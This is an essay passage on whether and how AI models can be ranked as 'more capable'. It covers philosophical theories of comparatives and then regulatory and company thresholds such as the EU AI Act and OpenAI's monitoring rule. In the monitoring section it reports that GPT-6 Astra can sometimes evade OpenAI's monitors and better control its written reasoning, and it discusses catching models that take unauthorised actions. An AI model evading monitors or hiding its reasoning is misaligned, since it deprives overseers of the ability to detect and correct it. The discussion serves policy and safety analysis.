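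One of their arguments is that "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's is better" sounds valid, and so does the same inference with any other adjective. The inference would be invalid if rankings had gaps, as they do on the incompleteness theory, because B could then fail to be as capable as A without A being more capable than B.

A defender of gaps might say that people who compare two papers assume the papers are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this with a conditional. Suppose Taylor's paper is better written than Kyle's but less accurate, and a teacher remarks that even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, Taylor will only get an A−. If the teacher were assuming that the papers can be ranked, a listener could object to that assumption, but nobody would.

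Another argument starts from the inference "Kara is healthy and Sam is not, so Kara is healthier than Sam". Dorr and colleagues call the general form Strong Monotonicity. It sounds harmless, but it conflicts with the idea that hard comparisons are gaps, as these five models show:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Total at w = 0.3 | Total at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 69.0 | 81.0 |
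| B | 70 | 75 | 73.5 | 71.5 |
| C | 80 | 60 | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 67.0 | 63.0 |
| E | 70 | 55 | 59.5 | 65.5 |

The two weightings disagree about every pair of neighbours in the table, so on the incompleteness theory neither neighbour is more capable than the other. But A is better than E at both things. Suppose people count A as capable and E as not. Then at least one pair of neighbours from A to E must include one model that is capable and one that isn't. By Strong Monotonicity, the capable one is more capable than its neighbour, which contradicts the claim that neither is.

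One could avoid the contradiction by saying that no gap crosses the line between capable and not capable. Dorr and colleagues object that trade-offs between dimensions are just as hard at that line as anywhere else. The same reasoning applies to "very capable" and "one of the most capable", so anyone defending this view would need a special exception at each of those lines too.

### How Dorr and colleagues explain the hard cases

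People say things that seem to refute Comparability, for example that neither George Carlin nor Richard Pryor was funnier than the other, but that the two comedians weren't equally funny. Dorr and colleagues compare this to saying that a man with thinning hair isn't bald but isn't *not* bald either. Nobody takes that remark as a contradiction, since the speaker means that the man is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. Likewise, Carlin wasn't definitely funnier, Pryor wasn't definitely funnier, and they weren't definitely equally funny, but one of the three can still be true.

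They treat the small-improvement argument similarly. None of its premises is definitely false, but they can't all be true together. They also suspect that the argument proves too much. If a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, it would be pedantic to object that one more term of teaching would then put one candidate ahead. People often use "equally good" loosely, and start to use it more strictly when someone mentions a tiny difference.

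Some apparent counterexamples come from the word "and". If each model is better at one of the two subjects, neither is "at least as good at mathematics and coding" as the other, because people normally take that phrase to mean at least as good in each subject. Dorr and colleagues don't count such phrases as real comparatives, so they don't treat them as counterexamples. Listing the dimensions can therefore change the question. "A is better at mathematics and coding than B" is plainly false in this case, even when "A is more capable than B" is open to dispute.

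Dorr and colleagues argue against Chang using two series of careers. Each series improves in tiny steps, and every career is hard to compare with its counterparts in the other series. Someone who finds these comparisons hard will also want to deny, at each step, that one career is good and the next one isn't. Together, those denials imply that if the best career in the series is good, so is the worst. The denials must therefore depend on vagueness, and Dorr and colleagues see no difference in kind between them and the judgements that neither career is better.

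Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, defend gaps against the arguments from Strong Monotonicity as they apply to "good". One could resist the principle for "capable" with Sassoon's account of words such as "healthy", on which the plain adjective and the comparative can have different tests. Suppose a capable model must score at least 65 on both dimensions, and a more capable one must do better on both. B is then capable and A is not, but B is not more capable than A. This usage is coherent, yet "B is capable and A isn't, but B isn't more capable" sounds contradictory, which is the kind of evidence Dorr and colleagues rely on.

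A more serious difficulty is that Comparability seems to require a fact about which weighting is right, when nothing in the way people use "capable" favours 0.5 over 0.4. Dorr and colleagues answer that this is no stranger than a single cent making the difference between a good career and one that isn't good. They assume that every person is either bald or not bald, and anyone who accepts that already accepts hidden boundaries of this sort. Their answer is persuasive only to people who share that assumption, which they do not defend.

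### What the theories imply for A and B

| Theory | "A is more capable than B" | "One is at least as capable as the other" |
|---|---|---|
| Incompleteness | False | False |
| Parity | False | False, but the two are comparable |
| Vagueness, where every rule gives a full ranking | Indeterminate | True |
| Comparability (Dorr and colleagues) | Neither definitely true nor definitely false | True |

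The sentence is well-formed on every theory. It has to be meaningful to be false, and on the other two theories it would become true if the context raised the lowest admissible weight above 3/7. On every theory, too, nobody is entitled to assert it while the admissible weights range from 0.3 to 0.7. Comparability guarantees that some ranking of A and B is correct, but it doesn't provide a way to find out which.

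In practice, these theories differ mainly in how a critic can reply when a company calls A more capable. On the first two, the critic can say that the claim is false, while on the others the critic can say only that it goes beyond what the word and the facts settle. Parity also matters for choice, because Chang thinks that people can choose between two options for good reasons only if the options are comparable. On her view, a buyer who picks A over B when the two are on a par may still be acting for a reason. Her 2002 article leaves the explanation of how such a choice works for later.

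### Whether AI systems belong on one scale

AI researchers and philosophers have a similar dispute about intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and they argue that no one can list and weight them without making arbitrary choices. If Model X gives a system an intelligence level of 3.56, there will always be an equally plausible Model Y that gives a very different result. (Model X and Model Y here are ways of scoring intelligence, not AI systems.)

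Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange" by human standards, with superhuman and subhuman abilities side by side. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do. They think this mistake shows only a blind spot, and they point out that people fall for optical illusions. If intelligence were a single quantity, the mistake would show that the classifier was far below human level. They are just as wary of impressive results. Language models have scored above the human average on IQ tests, but those tests were designed for people, in whom puzzle-solving may go along with other abilities that an AI system lacks.

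The argument about Model X and Model Y is convincing against exact scores, but it doesn't rule out rankings. If X gives mathematics a weight of 0.6, A scores 78, B scores 72, and E (the last model in the earlier table) scores 64. If Y gives it a weight of 0.3, they score 69, 73.5 and 59.5. The two methods give every model a different score and reverse the order of A and B, but both put A well above E. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept a comparison of this kind when they write that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". That is very close to saying that the admissible weightings agree.

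*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces many disagreements in the field to two views of intelligence, which it places at the ends of a spectrum. Realists believe in a single universal capacity that systems have to different extents, and are willing to say that X is more intelligent than Y. Pluralists believe in many capacities, each tied to its own setting, and may reject comparisons between systems as a category error. Researchers in between accept comparisons on a named task. The paper adds that even realists need not think all systems can be ranked in a single order, since different systems may be best under different resource limits.

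If the pluralists who speak of a category error are right, saying that one thing is "more intelligent" than another makes no more sense than saying that seven is taller than five. Their best examples come from animals. A desert ant finds its way home by keeping track of the distance and direction it has walked, which works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest. Realists think ants and people solve the same problem, finding a path, by different means. Pluralists answer that human observers impose the description "path finding", and that the ant and the person face different problems.

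This reasoning is much weaker for two language models. Even if their inner workings differ, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 can receive the same contract to review or the same program to fix, and the same person can judge both answers. Oldenburg and colleagues also point out that if pluralism counts every strategy that suits its environment as intelligent, nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

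Ranking AI models doesn't require realism either. Realism is a claim about what produces success, while capability, in Harding and Sharadin's sense, concerns what a model would reliably succeed at. A could be ahead of E on every admissible weighting even if mathematics and coding had nothing in common inside either model.

### When a gap is large enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity, but they argue that large differences in intelligence are still possible. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet there is a clear gap between humans, who have reached the moon, and chimpanzees. They argue that a similar gap could open between AI and humans.

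Chang's example of Mozart and the bad sculptor makes the same point, and the incompleteness and vagueness theories agree with it, because all the admissible weightings can favour one side. It might seem to follow that the whole dispute is about close cases. But what matters is how one-sided the gap is. Suppose A leads by m points in mathematics and trails by c points in coding, and the lowest admissible weight on mathematics is w₀. A leads on every admissible weighting exactly when

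m/c > (1 − w₀)/w₀

If w₀ is 0.3, A's lead in mathematics has to be more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times its deficit in coding. In the original example, A leads by 20 points in mathematics and trails by 15 in coding, a ratio of about 1.3. Doubling both gaps would leave the ratio unchanged, so the weightings would still disagree.

A specialist can therefore be hard to rank even when its scores are very different from its rival's. A model with 100 in mathematics and 10 in coding leads B by 30 points in mathematics and trails by 65 in coding. B is ahead by 73.5 to 37 at w = 0.3, but the specialist is ahead by 73 to 71.5 at w = 0.7. Humans and chimpanzees are easier to rank because humans do better at so many of the things people count as intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would object that people chose what to count. That is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to measure intelligence from no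 particular point of view. The Legg-Hutter measure, for example, covers every computable environment, but its results depend heavily on how those environments are weighted. The objection matters less for a buyer comparing AI models, who can reasonably ask what the models can do for people.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what future systems will be like. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages over AI as long as the two are built differently, while Yudkowsky and Soares think AI could pull far ahead despite its limitations. Both could be right if the advantages people keep are small or unimportant enough. On either forecast, "more capable" can apply to some pairs of systems and be indeterminate for others.

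Astra leads Fable by 19.3% to 16.4% on GDPx but trails by 65% to 82% on Epoch AI's office tasks. Two tests are a thin basis for judging overall capability, but they illustrate how much the result can depend on the rule for combining scores. If the percentages are added, Astra comes out ahead only when GDPx has more than 85% of the weight, so Fable leads at every GDPx weight from 0.3 to 0.7. If the scores are multiplied, with the weights as exponents, Astra leads once GDPx has more than about 59% of the weight, so each model leads in part of that range. On these two tests, then, Fable is determinately more capable if adding is the only admissible rule, and the comparison is indeterminate if multiplying is also admissible.

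## Wording the claim in reports, company policies and laws

A vague comparison does little harm in conversation, because a listener can ask what the speaker meant. In a law or a company's safety rules, the same comparison may determine whether a developer has to notify a regulator or monitor a model during training.

### "High-impact capabilities" in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", such as testing the models for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents. Under Article 51, a model is in this group if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The definition names no dimension, although applying it requires ranking models twice, first to identify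 the most advanced ones and then to compare the new model with them.

A law that covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models is hard to apply to a model that leads on only one dimension. Suppose the most advanced models are A, which scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in coding, and B, which scores 70 and 75. A new model, C, scores 92 and 50. If a model has to match the best score on every dimension, C fails, but so do A and B, and legislators can't have meant to exclude the leaders. If a lead on any dimension is enough, C qualifies, but so does a mediocre model that leads only in writing limericks. If the law compares overall capability, someone has to choose how much weight each dimension gets, and C overtakes A only if mathematics gets more than about 83% of the weight.

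The purpose of the rules narrows down which capabilities matter. Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to large-scale effects on such things as public health, safety and security, so a lead in finding software vulnerabilities is relevant, unlike a lead in writing poetry. The purpose doesn't settle how far a model may trail in other capabilities before its one lead stops counting.

Legislators added a test that is much easier to apply. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain which computation counts and how to estimate it. One method multiplies six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that gives

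6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵

so the presumption applies. Anyone with the two numbers can check the result, but it measures what went into a model, and models have become more capable for the same amount of computation. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training computation alongside its general index, the ECI:

| Model | Released | Training operations (estimate) | Over 10²⁵? | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
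| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 142 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | No | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | 148 |

On these estimates, the two models below the threshold are more capable. The threshold also stays the same until the Commission amends it, while the most advanced models keep improving. If a company released a model like GPT-4 today, the law would presume that it matched the leading models, although it would be far behind them. The company could contest this by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the guidelines allow it to cite benchmark results.

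The Commission can also designate a model that is under the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size and training data, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and the state of the art for each kind of input and output. Some of the criteria, such as the number of business users, concern a model's reach rather than its capability. The annex doesn't weight the criteria, so C's developer can work out whether the presumption applies, but not whether the Commission would designate C for its lead in mathematics. These rules don't cover a model that does only one narrow job, however well it does it, because it isn't general-purpose. The guidelines give the example of a model that only transcribes speech.

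### OpenAI's threshold for monitoring

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own AI agents. OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning (training by reward) run and every evaluation of models "at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra". That phrase compares whole models and does not itself specify a dimension, a test or a margin. Whether an outsider could check that OpenAI had followed the rule depends on which dimension, test or margin its staff use to apply it.

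*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the version after GPT-6 Astra. It notes that the model's results on one group of biology tests fell slightly in this card, a safety document that OpenAI published with the model. If "at least as capable" meant matching GPT-6 Astra on every dimension, and the drop was real, a monitoring rule that used the phrase would wrongly exempt the newer model.

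A general index, such as the OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index in the system card, would avoid this result but may measure the wrong thing for this purpose. OpenAI wants to catch models that take unauthorised actions, and points out that a model with advanced hacking skills could do harm even if no user asked it to, including while the company is still developing it. The abilities that matter most are therefore breaking into systems and avoiding detection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to try. A future model could score lower than Astra on an index because it is worse at mathematics and medicine, but need more monitoring because it is better at hiding what it is doing.

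OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. It uses this label for models that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This threshold specifies a domain, a task and the conditions, and it does not compare the model with any other. "Many" and "well-protected" are still vague, but testers can argue about them using test results.

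Developers that rate models separately in each domain also don't need to rank them overall. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are both rated Critical in cybersecurity, but only GPT-6.2 Astra reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI can apply one set of safeguards to both models and additional safeguards to GPT-6.2 Astra without deciding how to weigh cybersecurity against self-improvement.

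The monitoring rule could take the same approach and cover any model that reaches GPT-6 Astra's level in cybersecurity, self-improvement or evading monitors. A lead on any one dimension is a poor test when any dimension can count, as the limericks show, but it is a sensible test for a short list of dangerous abilities. It also errs in the safer direction, because failing to monitor a dangerous model could be much worse than wasting some computing power on monitoring a harmless one. For the same reason, doubtful cases should count as covered. Many cases will be doubtful, because nobody knows at the start of a training run exactly how capable the model will be at the end.

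### Two figures for the lag of open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but a closed model is available only through its developer. Two good estimates from late 2026 of how far open models lag behind closed ones differ by a factor of two.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about three months on a general measure, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. The best open-weight model on 3 December, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a publicly available closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had first reached 93 days earlier. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch's index of cybersecurity tests, on which the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

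The two figures can both be right because they measure different things. Take an invented case in which the best closed models improve at the same steady rate in every field. An open-weight model is six months behind them in cybersecurity and two months behind in everything else. If cybersecurity has a quarter of the weight in a general index, the model's lag on that index is

0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3 months

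A general lag of three months therefore fits a cybersecurity lag of six, as long as the model is closer to the leaders elsewhere.

The two estimates cover different models and dates as well as different fields. Results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) make it possible to compare fields for one model on one date. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. Kimi did about as well on them as Claude Mythos 5, which AISI takes to represent the best closed models of June 2026. Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, so Kimi was then four to five months behind in this kind of hacking. On Raschka's index, it was only 64 days behind on the same date.

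Those 64 days had become 93 by 3 December, although Kimi had not changed. A lag measured up to the present grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so any report of it needs a date. The lag can also change abruptly. The best closed score rises in steps, so an open-weight model that scores a point or two higher may match a much later closed model. An average over a longer period is steadier. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index between January 2026 and its last update.

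The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not, which may make open-weight models look more capable than they are. But the public and private tests may also cover different skills. Even within cybersecurity, a model can be behind on average and ahead on a particular test. ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, but trailed it on other cybersecurity tests.

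AISI tracks the lag to anticipate when anyone will be able to download an ability without the safeguards that closed developers can apply. A government preparing for cyberattacks should therefore use a cybersecurity figure. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The three-month figure is more useful to a company deciding whether to switch to an open-weight model for general office work, if the index resembles that work.

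### How to write the claim

Most of the problems in these cases disappear if the writer takes a few steps before publishing.

1. List the dimensions that matter for the reader's purpose, ideally before seeing any results. If there is only one, name it and skip the last two steps.
2. Name the tests, with their versions and dates, and who ran them. Even an index score needs a date. Lee's analysis gives Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164, but Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the same model 166.
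3. Give the settings and tools. Epoch's table lists Claude Opus 4.6 under several settings, from no thinking to the maximum, with a single ECI of 155 for all of them. That number can't tell a customer how well the model works with thinking turned off.
4. Give the uncertainty of the difference between the models, not just of each score. Epoch's range for GPT-5 is 146 to 158 and its range for GPT-5.5 is 155 to 166. The overlap doesn't show that the two may be level, because an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty can move both scores the same way.
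5. State the weights, or the rule that produced them.
6. Try other weights that a reasonable reader might prefer, and report where the order changes.

Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 out of ten on each of ten abilities, so anyone can use those scores to rewrite "GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4" to name specific abilities.

| Version | Wording | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
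| Dominance | GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, and higher on seven. | One of the ten on which GPT-4 is better |
| Named dimension | GPT-5 is better at mathematics than GPT-4, by ten marks to four. | Better mathematics tests that put GPT-4 level or ahead |
| Index with weights | With each ability worth 10%, GPT-5 scored 57% and GPT-4 scored 27%. | An error in the marks or the addition |

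The dominance version is the most informative, because no choice of positive weights can reverse it, but it can seldom be used for two leading models released around the same time. Naming a dimension is usually best for a reader with a particular job in mind. An index is useful when the reader cares about several things at once, but if neither model dominates, the sentence should include the weight at which the order changes. Suppose A scores 90 in mathematics and 67 in coding, and B scores 70 and 75. An accurate summary would be: "With equal weights, A leads by 78.5 to 72.5. B leads if mathematics gets less than about 29% of the weight."

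The short form is good enough when every reasonable weighting gives the same answer, as with GPT-5 and GPT-4, or when everyone in the conversation has the same task in mind. It also does little harm as a headline if the details follow. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and reported the model's Critical rating in cybersecurity in the next sentence. A security team can act on that rating without deciding what "most capable" means. But if two models are close, or if a legal duty, a safety measure or a large purchase depends on which is ahead, the writer should use one of the longer versions.
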